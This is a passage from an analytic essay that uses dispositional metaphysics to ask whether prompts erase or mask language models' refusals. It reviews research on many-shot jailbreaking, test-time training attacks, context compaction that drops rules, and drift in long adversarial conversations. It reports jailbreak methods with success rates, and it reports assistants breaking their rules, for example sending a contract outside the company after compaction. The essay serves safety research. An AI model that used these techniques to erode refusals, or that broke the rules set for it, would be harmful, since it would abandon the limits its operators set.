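The fink view and the masking view disagree about whether a running model has lost anything after it reads a prompt. The answer depends partly on what reading physically does to the model, which varies between designs. Most language models keep an unaltered record of what they read. Others overwrite their record as they read, and a few experimental models retrain some of their own weights.

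### Attention adds without overwriting

The standard design for language models is the transformer. In each layer, attention turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. The key is like the label on a drawer, and the value is like the drawer's contents. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then averages their values, giving better matches more weight.

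The model saves the keys and values in a cache. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as "nearly lossless recall", because the model scans every saved key and value each time it processes a new token. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing a user types can alter the entries for earlier text, however long the conversation gets.

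New text can still outweigh old text because the shares in the average always add up to one. Suppose a token in an early instruction has four times the weight of any other token. With four other tokens, it makes up half of the average. With 396 others, it makes up 1 percent, even though its entry in the cache has not changed.

This looks like masking, but a thing can also lose a property when something is added to it, as a cup stops being empty when someone fills it. A defender of the fink view could say that refusal was based on the instruction's large share of attention, which the instruction lost during the conversation. But the prompt did not erase the instruction itself. In a standard transformer, any basis that a prompt removes must be a relation of this kind or an absence, such as the absence of a particular pattern of activations.

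Experiments on recall suggest that old text also remains influential. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models on text that repeatedly updates a value. As the updates accumulated, the models' wrong answers came increasingly from much earlier values. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models it compared, old information interfered with new information more than the reverse, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in people. These experiments tested memory for facts, not refusals. If text that alters a model's behavior works the same way, a later correction won't overwrite it either.

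Some transformers have layers that attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Older text passes out of these layers' reach once enough new text follows it, whatever the new text is about.

### A prompt as an implicit change of weights

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a model reading a context gives exactly the same output as it would without the context but with some of its weights changed. This seems to cast doubt on the argument from unchanged weights.

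In each layer, attention passes its output to a small network called an MLP. Let W be the MLP's first matrix of weights, A(x) the attention output for a token x without the context, and D the change that the context makes to that output. The equivalent change in the weights is

ΔW = (W D) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

where A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row and |A(x)| is its length.

For example, let W be the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let A(x) = (1, 0) and D = (0, 1).

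- **With the context,** attention outputs A(x) + D = (1, 1), and W leaves this unchanged. The result is (1, 1).
- **Without the context,** attention outputs only (1, 0). W D is (0, 1), and multiplying it by the row (1, 0) gives a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). W + ΔW therefore has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1).

The result makes prompting look like fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues use it to explain many-shot attacks. Some evidence suggests that the resemblance goes beyond algebra. Dherin and colleagues trained small transformers to fit straight-line relationships, then compared the implicit change produced by a set of examples with real fine-tuning on the same examples. The two changes reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions.

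The proof requires that A(x) not be zero. Its simplest form also leaves out skip connections, which carry a component's input around it and add it to the output. With skip connections, the equivalent model needs changes to both W and the biases, another set of parameters. Many current models have no biases, but Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to such designs in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. They tested it on two small Gemma 3 models, which they asked for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. With the right changes to its weights, a model without the prompt assigned almost the same probabilities to each next word as the original model with it.

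The mathematics is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that a prompt removes anything from the weights, partly because the change depends on the token. Take a second token with A(x) = (0, 1), and let the context again add D = (0, 1). The correct output is now (0, 2), but the altered matrix from the first example gives (0, 1). The second token needs a different ΔW, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Goldwaser and colleagues had to recalculate the changes for every token the model wrote. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights that the model applies to every token.

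Dherin and colleagues approximated the effect of a context with a single fixed change, which they call a "thought patch". They tested it on a one-layer transformer, and it became more accurate as they fitted it to more tokens, up to 100. They think an exact version is impossible for transformers in general.

The implicit change also disappears with the context. If a user deletes the earlier text, D and ΔW both become zero, whereas fine-tuned weights stay the same until someone changes them.

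Most importantly, the formula only redescribes the model's computation. Dherin and colleagues write that the computation with altered weights is "never performed on the hardware". Other weight changes would also fit. In the example above, a ΔW with rows (0, 5) and (1, 7) would also turn (1, 0) into (1, 1). The formula gives the smallest change that works, but Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many others give the same output, and that in theory a change to the final layer alone could produce the whole effect. We therefore can't use the result to determine whether a prompt has altered the particular weights that support refusal.

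The theorem also applies to every context, including one that leads to a refusal, and to architectures that don't use attention. Some of those architectures erase earlier input and transformers don't, so a theorem that holds for both can't show whether reading an input erases anything.

### Memories that overwrite themselves

A transformer's cache grows with every token, so long texts take a lot of memory and computation to process. Some models instead have a fixed-size memory, a matrix that they update as they process the text. Tandon and colleagues mention two large models, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H, that combine layers that use this kind of memory with ordinary attention.

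One common method of revision is the delta rule, which *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) combined with gradual forgetting. When a new key k and value v arrive, the model looks up what its memory S currently returns for k and corrects the difference. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) gives the step as

S_new = S + β (v − S k) kᵀ

where β is the strength of the correction.

Suppose the memory S has rows (2, 5) and (4, 6). For the key (1, 0), it returns its first column, (2, 4). A token then arrives with the same key and the value (7, 1), and β is 1. The model adds the difference, (7, 1) − (2, 4) = (5, −3), to the first column. The new memory has rows (7, 5) and (1, 6), so it returns (7, 1) for this key, and the old value (2, 4) is gone. The second column, which belongs to the key (0, 1), is unchanged. If β were 0.5, the memory would return (4.5, 2.5), halfway between the old value and the new one.

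*KDA+* (2026) splits this step into removing the memory's old value for the key and inserting the new one. Many designs also shrink the whole memory slightly at each token. Multiplying it by 0.99 each time would leave less than 1 percent of an entry after 500 tokens. According to *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 shrink the memory and add to it without first subtracting the old value for a key, so old entries fade but are not selectively replaced.

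In these models, reading an input can erase stored information. If a developer's instruction to refuse certain requests exists only in the memory, and later text overwrites it, the conversation has literally lost a basis for refusal. A straightforward retention test would be to hold that part of the memory fixed while the model reads the rest of the prompt.

But this kind of memory is normally blank when a conversation begins, so a prompt can erase only what earlier text put there, not the effects of safety training on the weights. If the model also has ordinary attention layers, their caches may still contain the instruction.

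Tandon and colleagues tested such models' recall by hiding a pass-key in a long text and asking for it. At 8,000 tokens, a model with full attention and one with the Gated DeltaNet memory both found it every time. At 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model found it 99 percent of the time and the Gated DeltaNet model 7 percent. A model that could attend only to the most recent 8,000 tokens also scored 7 percent. The Gated DeltaNet model had that window too, so its memory seems to have added nothing on this task. This doesn't prove that later text overwrote the pass-key, because the memory may never have stored it accurately.

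### Models that train while they read

The delta rule can also be seen as a form of training, in which the memory is a tiny model that learns to return v when given k. Test-time training extends this idea. *Select-TTT* (2026) describes the general method, in which a model sets aside some parameters as "fast weights", adjusts them with a training step as it reads, and uses the adjusted weights to process the text.

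When fast weights start out as part of the trained model, reading an input can change something that safety training put there. This makes test-time training the most literal candidate for a fink. The argument from unchanged weights doesn't apply here, because the weights do change.

Tandon and colleagues built a model that predicts each token of its context and adjusts its weights to reduce the errors, as it did in pre-training. It adjusts only the MLPs in the last quarter of its layers. Each of those layers also has a second MLP that never changes, to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. The researchers didn't design this second MLP to protect refusals, and whether it would is an open question.

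Systems differ in whether they change their weights in time to affect a reply. Tandon and colleagues' model adjusts its weights once per batch of about 1,000 tokens. A harmful request of 50 words at the start of a conversation would not change the weights before the model began to answer, and a short answer would be complete before the first adjustment, so only a longer prompt could act as a fink. The method in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) always writes the prompt into the fast weights before the model produces its first word.

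These are research systems. The largest model Tandon and colleagues trained had 3 billion parameters. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), which adapts existing models instead of building new ones, reports results for a 4-billion-parameter model. It also says that the prevailing practice is to train a model once and then deploy it with fixed weights. *Select-TTT* lists two obstacles to wider use: many versions need special layers and expensive training from scratch, and updating the weights token by token is slow on current hardware.

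In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after this treatment. They briefly trained each of seven open-weight models on each of 50 harmful requests before it answered, and discarded the changes afterward. For each request, they collected ten replies and recorded whether at least one was harmful.

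When the models trained on only the plain request, they gave harmful replies to an average of 17 percent of requests, up from 4 percent. When an attacker also supplied harmful training material, the average rose above 90 percent. Some of the trained models produced garbled text that an automated judge mistook for harmful answers, so the researchers counted those replies as safe.

The result for plain requests is more interesting here, though the effect is smaller. This experiment can involve a fink even on the narrow reading of the stimulus, because the harmful request itself triggers the change, which is complete before the reply begins. The original weights return afterwards, but a finkish loss needn't be permanent.

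The experiment includes a crude retention test. When the researchers switched off the training, the models kept their original weights and nearly always refused the same requests, as Lewis's analysis would lead us to expect of a finkish disposition. But switching off the training holds every weight in place, so it doesn't identify which weights matter, and it would also prevent the training from adding a mask. A finer test would let the model train while holding fixed only the weights that seem to support refusal.

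The effect also varied between models. The two largest, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, hardly changed when they trained on plain requests. Gemma 7B's rate of harmful outcomes rose from 10 to 18 percent after one training step, then fell to 6 percent after two. With 50 requests, that rise amounts to only four more harmful outcomes. All seven were ordinary models that the researchers trained further, whereas Tandon and colleagues prepare their models in advance to learn as they read. A model prepared that way might keep its refusals better or worse than these did.

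### Software that drops earlier text

The software around a model can also remove text from a long conversation, regardless of the model's design. A model can read only so much at once, so when a conversation approaches the limit, the software often replaces the older part with a summary, which engineers call compaction. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the products that do this. A language model usually writes the summary, but *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats compaction as a property of the agent's design and notes that Codex follows the same procedure whichever model it runs.

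A summary of a conversation can leave out the assistant's rules. In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) gives the example of an office assistant that must never email anyone outside the company. Early on, a user asks it to send a contract to an external lawyer, and it refuses. Later the software summarizes the conversation, keeping the state of the task but not the rule. The user asks again, and the assistant sends the contract.

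Chen tested seven models on nine tasks of this kind. While the rule was in the context, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it 30 percent of the time, and the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 59 percent. The effect may be common in practice, since *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real programming sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

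One of Chen's experiments is in effect a retention test. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rules 60 percent of the time when it worked from a summary that omitted them. When Chen put the rules back into the same summary, it never broke them. It also obeyed them throughout a long, unsummarized conversation, so the length of the text did not cause the violations. In another experiment, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 percent when it worked from summaries written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

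The rule was thus a basis of the refusal, and removing it led the model to comply. But compaction is not normally a fink. The software acts because the conversation has grown long, not because of a forbidden request, and it has usually finished before the request arrives. The case resembles the glass that someone toughened yesterday. An exception would be a request so long that it pushed the conversation over the limit, and the software dropped the rule before the model replied. If the conversation bears the disposition, the software would then be a fink outside the model, like a router that switches models in response to a request.

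If the disposition belongs to the weights, compaction doesn't remove it, because the model is still disposed to follow the rule whenever it can read the rule. The same is true when software deletes entries from a transformer's cache to save memory, which is one way a transformer can lose text even though its design never overwrites any.

Most of the rules that the models broke were company policies, such as a spending limit, rather than prohibitions on seriously harmful help. Chen compared company policies with safety norms that models already tend to follow because of their training. Compaction raised violations of the policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of the safety norms by only 6. Violations of two of those norms, which prohibit disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off security logs, did not increase.

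## Many-shot prompts: a loss that grows with each example

A many-shot prompt contains a long scripted dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, followed by the real request. Like any prompt, it can add to what a standard transformer has already read but can't erase it. Most models refuse the real request after only a handful of example exchanges, but many comply after hundreds.

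Experimenters can lengthen such a prompt step by step and measure the model at each length to see whether safe behavior disappears gradually or all at once, as when Martin's electro-fink cuts the power.

### The power law

Anil, Durmus and colleagues showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) that models lose their safe behavior gradually as a prompt includes more examples. They tested models from several developers, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently led it to give harmful replies. On requests for harmful help, its share of harmful replies was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

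Counting harmful replies reveals little while they are still rare, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful replies. They expressed it as a negative log-likelihood (NLL). If a reply has probability P, its NLL is −ln P, so a certain reply scores 0 and an unlikely one scores high. With n examples in the prompt, the average followed a power law:

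NLL = C n^(−α) + K

C reflects how unlikely the harmful replies are initially, α sets how quickly the NLL falls as examples accumulate, and K is the level it approaches after very many examples.

The following numbers are invented to show how the law works, with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0:

| Examples | NLL | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | about 2% |
| 16 | 2 | about 14% |
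| 64 | 1 | about 37% |

Each time the number of examples quadruples, the NLL halves, with no sudden change at any particular number. The probability of a harmful answer climbs from the start, even while the model is still refusing. Someone who saw only the replies might see several refusals and then a harmful answer, and wrongly conclude that the last few examples had broken something.

The law describes the probability of particular replies, which is different from the attack success rate. A long harmful answer can be worded in many ways, so each exact wording is very improbable even when the model will almost certainly comply. Agarwal (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, also found that this kind of measure is a limited guide to how well a model performs a task.

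Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia and logic questions. They took this as evidence that many-shot prompts work through ordinary in-context learning. If they do, that supports the suggestion that in-context learning is Lewis's B*, the property that makes a conversation lose the basis of refusal. But similar power laws are weak evidence of a shared cause, since quite different processes can produce them.

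A prompt can weaken a model's disposition to refuse one kind of request while leaving its disposition to refuse another kind largely intact. When all the examples concerned discrimination, the model still resisted requests involving deception, but examples from a broad range of other topics did weaken that resistance.

### Can training stop the decline?

Anil and colleagues found that safety training made harmful replies less likely at the outset but hardly changed α. In the invented example, this would be like doubling C to 16. The model would still reach an NLL of 1, but after 256 examples instead of 64. Training on many-shot prompts themselves had much the same effect and, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), "merely delayed" the harmful replies. In Lewis's terms, the training seems to have strengthened the basis of refusal without affecting whatever makes a conversation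 lose that basis.

A later experiment had a different result. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the power law in Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some in which an assistant refused at the end of a many-shot prompt. The fine-tuning flattened the slope substantially and, on some sets of requests, eliminated the decline.

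With 48 examples in the prompt, two AI judges rated 54 and 56 percent of the original model's replies to one set of harmful requests as appropriate. Both judges rated 98 percent of the fine-tuned model's replies as appropriate. Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had not because their training data included attacks in an altered format. Without those attacks, the model didn't generalize beyond its training set.

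The fine-tuned model did as well as the original at inferring a rule about strings of ones and zeros from examples alone, and it scored about the same on a test of general conversation. So a model can become less susceptible to harmful examples without losing in-context learning in general. The susceptibility therefore looks more separable from the rest of the model than it would if reducing it meant losing all in-context learning.

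It still doesn't meet Tugby's test for an intrinsic fink, because Ackerman and Panickssery adjusted the weights in every layer rather than simply detaching something. That is more like turning aluminum into an alloy than detaching Batfink's modulator.

It is also unclear how far the protection extends. Ackerman and Panickssery gave the model's limit as 8,192 tokens and tested no more than 48 examples. They expected, by extrapolation, that the fine-tuned model would start failing on one set of requests at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on up to 128,000 tokens, so an experimenter could test this prediction directly.

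### The drift of a single request

A power law describes the model's outputs. To study its internal activations, Chen and colleagues put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request. They recorded the activations at the request's last token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and plotted them on two axes fitted to plain harmful and harmless prompts.

The request had the same wording regardless of the number of examples. With one example, the activations were among those of ordinary harmful requests, which the models refuse. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, they moved step by step toward those of harmless requests, and with 16 they formed a separate cluster entirely on the harmless side.

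Chen and colleagues also measured attack success rates with up to 256 examples, and tested a repair in which they added one refused request to the end of the prompt. Their main table and their text disagree about how many harmful examples some of the figures refer to:

| Model | Success rate without the repair | Number of harmful examples | Success rate with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 32 in the table, 64 in the text | 4.2% |
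| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 32 in the table, 256 in the text | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 32 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 32 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | 256 | 2.1% at most |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | 256 | 2.5% at most |

According to the text, Qwen's success rate was 22.0 percent with 32 examples and rose to 39.5 percent as the prompts grew longer. Llama's rate peaked at 63.5 percent with 64 examples, so longer prompts did not increase it further.

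The drift can't be the whole explanation on either version of the numbers. With 16 examples, Qwen's activations for the request that Chen and colleagues tracked had already crossed to the harmless side. Yet with 32 examples, Qwen gave harmful answers to fewer than half of the requests. The comparison is rough, because they tracked activations for one request and measured success on many. But it suggests that a model can represent a request much as it represents harmless ones, at least along these two axes, and still not give a harmful answer.

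Chen and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning, in which each harmful example shifts the model's activations roughly as a training step on that example would. Agarwal's finding that learning from many examples in a prompt can rival supervised fine-tuning makes this a reasonable description of the effect. But it doesn't show that the prompt has removed anything from the model's weights. To test the comparison, an experimenter could fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and check whether the request's activations move in the same direction.

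### Evidence instead of training

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, explain in-context learning as weighing evidence, which doesn't have to resemble training. They assume that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and that safety training makes the harmful mode improbable but not impossible. Each harmful example then raises the odds that the harmful mode fits the current text, and each safe example lowers them.

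If λ is the initial probability of the harmful mode and every harmful example contributes evidence α (a different quantity from the α in the power law), then after k examples

log-odds of the harmful mode = ln(λ / (1 − λ)) + kα

For example, again with invented numbers, let λ be 1 percent and α be 0.5. The log-odds start at about −4.6. Ten examples raise them to 0.4, a probability of 60 percent, and twenty raise them to 5.4, or more than 99 percent. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then leveling off.

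At the top of the curve, each further example in the evidence model reduces the remaining probability of the safe mode by about the same factor, whereas under a power law with K = 0, the number of examples has to be multiplied each time to achieve the same reduction.

Zhang and colleagues tested their predictions on models that read both images and text. In one of these, Qwen3-VL-8B, two clusters described the activations better than one, three or four did. But the prompts contained different kinds of examples, and two kinds of prompt could produce two clusters without any switch between modes. Chen and colleagues also found orderly intermediate positions, which look more like continuous movement than a jump between modes.

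The masking view has a natural interpretation in the evidence model, in which the safe mode survives every prompt and the examples only make it less likely to determine the reply. But a defender of the fink view could say that the basis of refusal was the conversation's initial odds in favor of the safe mode, which the examples reversed. The two sides would then agree about the mathematics but disagree about what has the disposition.

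### Is length enough?

The harmful examples may matter less than the amount of text. Kim and colleagues compared prompts of the same length that contained different numbers of examples, and found that the success rate depended mainly on length. In Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler could be effective. As prompts grew longer, the success rate typically peaked early, fell, and rose again near the model's context limit.

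If filler can do this, in-context learning can't be the full explanation, because filler contains no examples of compliance to learn from. A long text might instead reduce the share of attention that the model gives to whatever supports refusal, which would be closer to masking the disposition to refuse than to teaching the model to comply.

However, most of these tests also included an instruction that pushed the model to misbehave. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models largely resisted until the text was close to its maximum length. So for shorter prompts, the experiments mainly show how extra text affects an attack already under way.

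Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, provide stronger evidence that content matters. They mixed harmful examples with harmless ones, in which an assistant answers an ordinary question. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B, prompts with the same number of examples led to more compliance when a larger share of the examples were harmful. If only length mattered, this share would have made no difference.

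They also kept the number of harmful examples fixed and put more and more harmless ones before them. Although this made the prompts longer, it made compliance less common in Llama and Gemma and had no clear effect in OLMo. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, mostly kept refusing whatever the mixture, even with 128 examples, so the ability to learn from context does not inevitably produce this weakness.

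Training affects what a model learns from the harmless examples. An early version of OLMo was more likely to answer harmful requests after examples of an assistant answering ordinary ones, as though it had learned to comply with requests in general. The effect disappeared after a further stage of training on preferred and rejected replies.

Dai and Patel also examined whether models copied a fixed opening phrase from the examples. When the phrase was a neutral label, Llama used it in 87 percent of its refusals, so it was learning from the examples while still refusing. Gemma almost never copied an opening phrase when it refused, though it often did when it complied. In-context learning can evidently occur without undermining refusal, so anyone who calls it a fink has to say which part of what the model learns undermines refusal.

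### One refusal at the end

How well the repair tested by Chen and colleagues worked depended heavily on where they put the refused request. On Llama, the attack's success rate was 4.2 percent with the request at the end, 42.5 percent with it among the harmful examples, and 58.0 percent with it at the start. If the unrepaired rate of 63.5 percent was measured on prompts with 64 examples, even the small improvement from putting the request at the start may be due to a difference in prompt length. The difference between the start and the end doesn't depend on the unrepaired rate.

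Anil and colleagues had similarly found that, on prompts with 205 harmful examples, placing refusals at the start reduced the success rate only from 61 to 54 percent. Dai and Patel found that the most recent examples had the most influence on the three models that responded to them.

These results fit poorly with both accounts of how the examples work. In the simplest form of each, the examples' contributions add up regardless of order, so a refusal should count about as much at the beginning as at the end. To explain the results, either account would need to give later text more weight.

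The repair might have restored the old basis of refusal, supplied a substitute, or acted as a new instruction. Chen and colleagues favor the first explanation, since they describe the added refusal as pulling the request's representation back to where it was. But they put the refusal after the request, and in a standard transformer, later text can't change the activations at earlier tokens. The activations at the request's last token, where they measured the drift, must therefore stay where the harmful examples had moved them.

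At most, the activations at the end of the longer prompt might resemble those that normally precede a refusal. Even this is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues report success rates for the repaired prompts, not activations.

When Anil and colleagues put written warnings before and after a many-shot prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 61 to 2 percent. The warnings could have had such a large effect by acting as a new instruction, without restoring any disposition the examples had removed. Similarly, a warning sign may well stop people from hitting a glass, but it doesn't restore the glass's molecular structure.

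Yet with the added refusal, the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, so the refusal doesn't seem to act as an order to refuse everything. It raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous only from 9.0 to 9.2 percent, and it hardly affected scores in mathematics and other subjects. The model may be using its original ability to recognize harmful requests, which would fit the masking view, or it may be imitating the new example, in which a refusal follows a harmful request. If it is imitating, in-context learning would be providing a substitute for the disposition it had undermined.

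Two further comparisons would help to separate these possibilities. The first would put harmless requests after the same long series of harmful examples and the final refusal, to check that the model still answers these requests. The second would replace the final refusal with a refusal of a harmless request. If that prevented harmful replies just as well, but also made the model refuse harmless requests, it would suggest that the model was only copying the latest reply.

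As things stand, the repair is better evidence for a substitute or an instruction than for the return of the original basis.

### When the disposition weakens

In Lewis's circuit-breaker example, the loss of the disposition interrupts a response that has already begun. A many-shot prompt also acts gradually, but each example adds to the change that prevents the refusal. This change builds up before the model reads the final request, so the model hasn't begun to refuse it. It is as if each step toward Martin's wire slightly loosened its connection to the generator, leaving hardly any power by the time someone touched it.

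If the stimulus is the final request alone, the loss is therefore not finkish. The success rates support this, since each one describes what happens when the request follows a certain number of examples. After enough examples, the disposition to refuse is already weak, and the request only reveals the weakness.

The scripted answers in the examples seem to weaken the disposition, rather than the harmful requests, even though those requests mean the stimulus has been present all along. Ackerman and Panickssery also tested conversations in which an assistant had refused a long series of harmful requests, and neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one then gave a truly inappropriate reply.

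If the stimulus is the whole prompt, the timing fits a finkish disposition. The model would refuse the request without the examples, so the conversation plausibly has the basis of a disposition to refuse when the prompt begins. The examples then change the conversation's state before the model replies. Whether this change removes the basis or masks it is still open. The disposition can count as finkish only if it belongs to the conversation, because the model's weights don't change.

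Even then, the loss is usually partial. Lewis's finkish glass loses its fragility completely, but at the 39.5 percent success rate, Qwen still gave no harmful answer to about 60 percent of the requests. Manley and Wasserman think that things can be more or less disposed to respond. If so, a prompt can finkishly weaken a disposition without removing it.

The drift measurements suggest a retention test for many-shot prompts. An experimenter could record the model's activations for a request that follows one harmful example, then restore those activations when the same request follows 64 examples. If the model refused again but still answered harmless requests, the examples probably work by moving the request's activations away from the recorded ones. If the model still complied, the drift might be only a by-product of whatever stops it from refusing.

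## Long conversations: gradual drift away from safe behavior

A many-shot prompt delivers all its examples in one message, written by someone trying to get past the model's training. In a long conversation, the model writes about half of the text, and the user may not be trying to attack it. OpenAI had people in distress in mind when it warned that safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Measurements of models' activations only partly support the idea that this is a slow version of a many-shot prompt, in which each exchange takes away a little more of the disposition to refuse.

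### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used the role-playing experiment in *The Assistant Axis* to develop a way to measure how far a model has moved from its default character. Their three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same 240 questions in each of the 275 roles and as themselves. For each character, the researchers averaged the model's activations across its replies. These averages differed mainly in how closely the character resembled the default Assistant, with roles such as evaluator and consultant close to it and roles such as ghost and bard far from it.

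The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of the role-played characters to the default Assistant. Projecting a model's activations onto this axis gives the model's position, a number that is higher when the model is closer to the default Assistant.

Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although no simulated user was attempting an attack.

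In a separate experiment on whether position matters for safety, researchers gave a model a character to play and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question on the next turn. The further the model was from the Assistant on the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer on the second. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful answers. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, and even those far from it did not always give them. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The correlation may overstate the effect of position, because the instruction to play the character was still in the context when the researchers asked the harmful question.

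### Does the loss accumulate?

Lu and colleagues tested how well 15,000 user messages predicted a model's position. The latest message predicted the position well, with an R squared (the share of the variation a prediction accounts for) of 0.53 to 0.77, but it predicted the change from the previous position poorly, with an R squared of 0.10. If each message removed a little of the disposition to refuse, its content should predict that change.

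An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a user sends two practical messages and then three about grief:

| Message | Position if it depends on the latest message | Position if losses accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Practical | 8 | 8 |
| 2. Practical | 8 | 8 |
| 3. Grief | 2 | 6 |
| 4. Grief | 2 | 4 |
| 5. Grief | 2 | 2 |

The model ends up at 2 either way. If its position depends on the latest message, each message about grief puts it at 2, so it falls by 6 the first time and then stays there. If losses accumulate, each message about grief lowers its position by 2, taking it to 6, then 4, then 2. The real measurements look more like the first pattern, in which a sixth message about something practical would bring the model straight back to 8.

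A drifting model would then be like a thermometer in a slowly heated room. Its position would change gradually because the messages do, rather than because something inside the model is running down.

The earlier conversation could still affect the model through the user's messages. By the twelfth turn, a user may write something they would never have written at the start, partly because of what the model has said since. Earlier text may also explain some of the 23 to 47 percent of the variation in position that the latest message doesn't.

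One of the study's conversations suggests that the model can recover its safe behavior while the text that altered it is still in the context. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen then consistently gave unethical information. After the user made several requests for ordinary explanations, Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's normal range. When the user next asked for something harmful, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. It still complied in the other half, so the first message must have changed more than Qwen's position.

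### Users who persist

The strongest evidence that safe behavior weakens as a conversation goes on comes from tests in which the user keeps pursuing the same harmful aim. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who wouldn't give up. An automated judge rated 85 to 100 percent of first replies as safe, depending on the model and the request. By the sixth reply the range was 38 to 61 percent, and by the 51st it was 15 to 44 percent.

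The simulated user's messages generally became safer as the conversation went on, yet the model's replies kept getting worse. This is hard to explain if only the latest message matters. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. They also point out that a message can look harmless to a classifier and still serve a harmful aim. For example, "Please continue" is harmless in itself, but its meaning depends on the earlier conversation.

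The average also doesn't show how any one conversation changes. If each conversation switched suddenly from refusing to complying, but at a different point, the average over thousands of conversations would still decline smoothly. Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of safe replies fell by 44 percentage points over the first five replies after the opening one, and by 18 points over the next 45.

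*TAF-MED* (2026) found that a single follow-up can be enough to make a model's replies unsafe. In 4,000 conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves, 26 percent of first replies, 63 percent of second replies and 53 percent of third replies were unsafe. About a fifth of the conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, 80 percent of second replies were unsafe after follow-ups based on social comparison, compared with 22 percent after follow-ups about pharmacies and obtaining drugs. These changes don't look like gradual drift, because they are large, depend on the latest message and sometimes reverse.

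Drift also depends on the topic. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tested how models respond to children, found that the models' replies got worse over a conversation mainly on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and health, while replies to harmless prompts were generally more stable. This fits the finding that models drift more along the Assistant Axis in therapy-like conversations than in coding.

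Coding sessions can still change how a model talks, though a change of manner is not a loss of safe behavior. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real programming sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question. Asked for its favorite programming language, a model that would normally say it has no preferences might now answer "Python". In a test of 23 models on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.3 points lower on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner than they did after meaningless text of the same length. Across 57 sessions, the shift was present by the first measurement and didn't grow afterward, which again counts against slow accumulation. However, the size of the shift depended on which model did the judging.

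### Activation capping as a retention test

If a model's position on the Assistant Axis is part of the basis of refusal, holding it in place should bring refusals back. Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping, which sets a minimum for the position:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position, and τ is the minimum. The formula raises the position to τ if it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

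For example, let v = (1, 0) and τ = 3.

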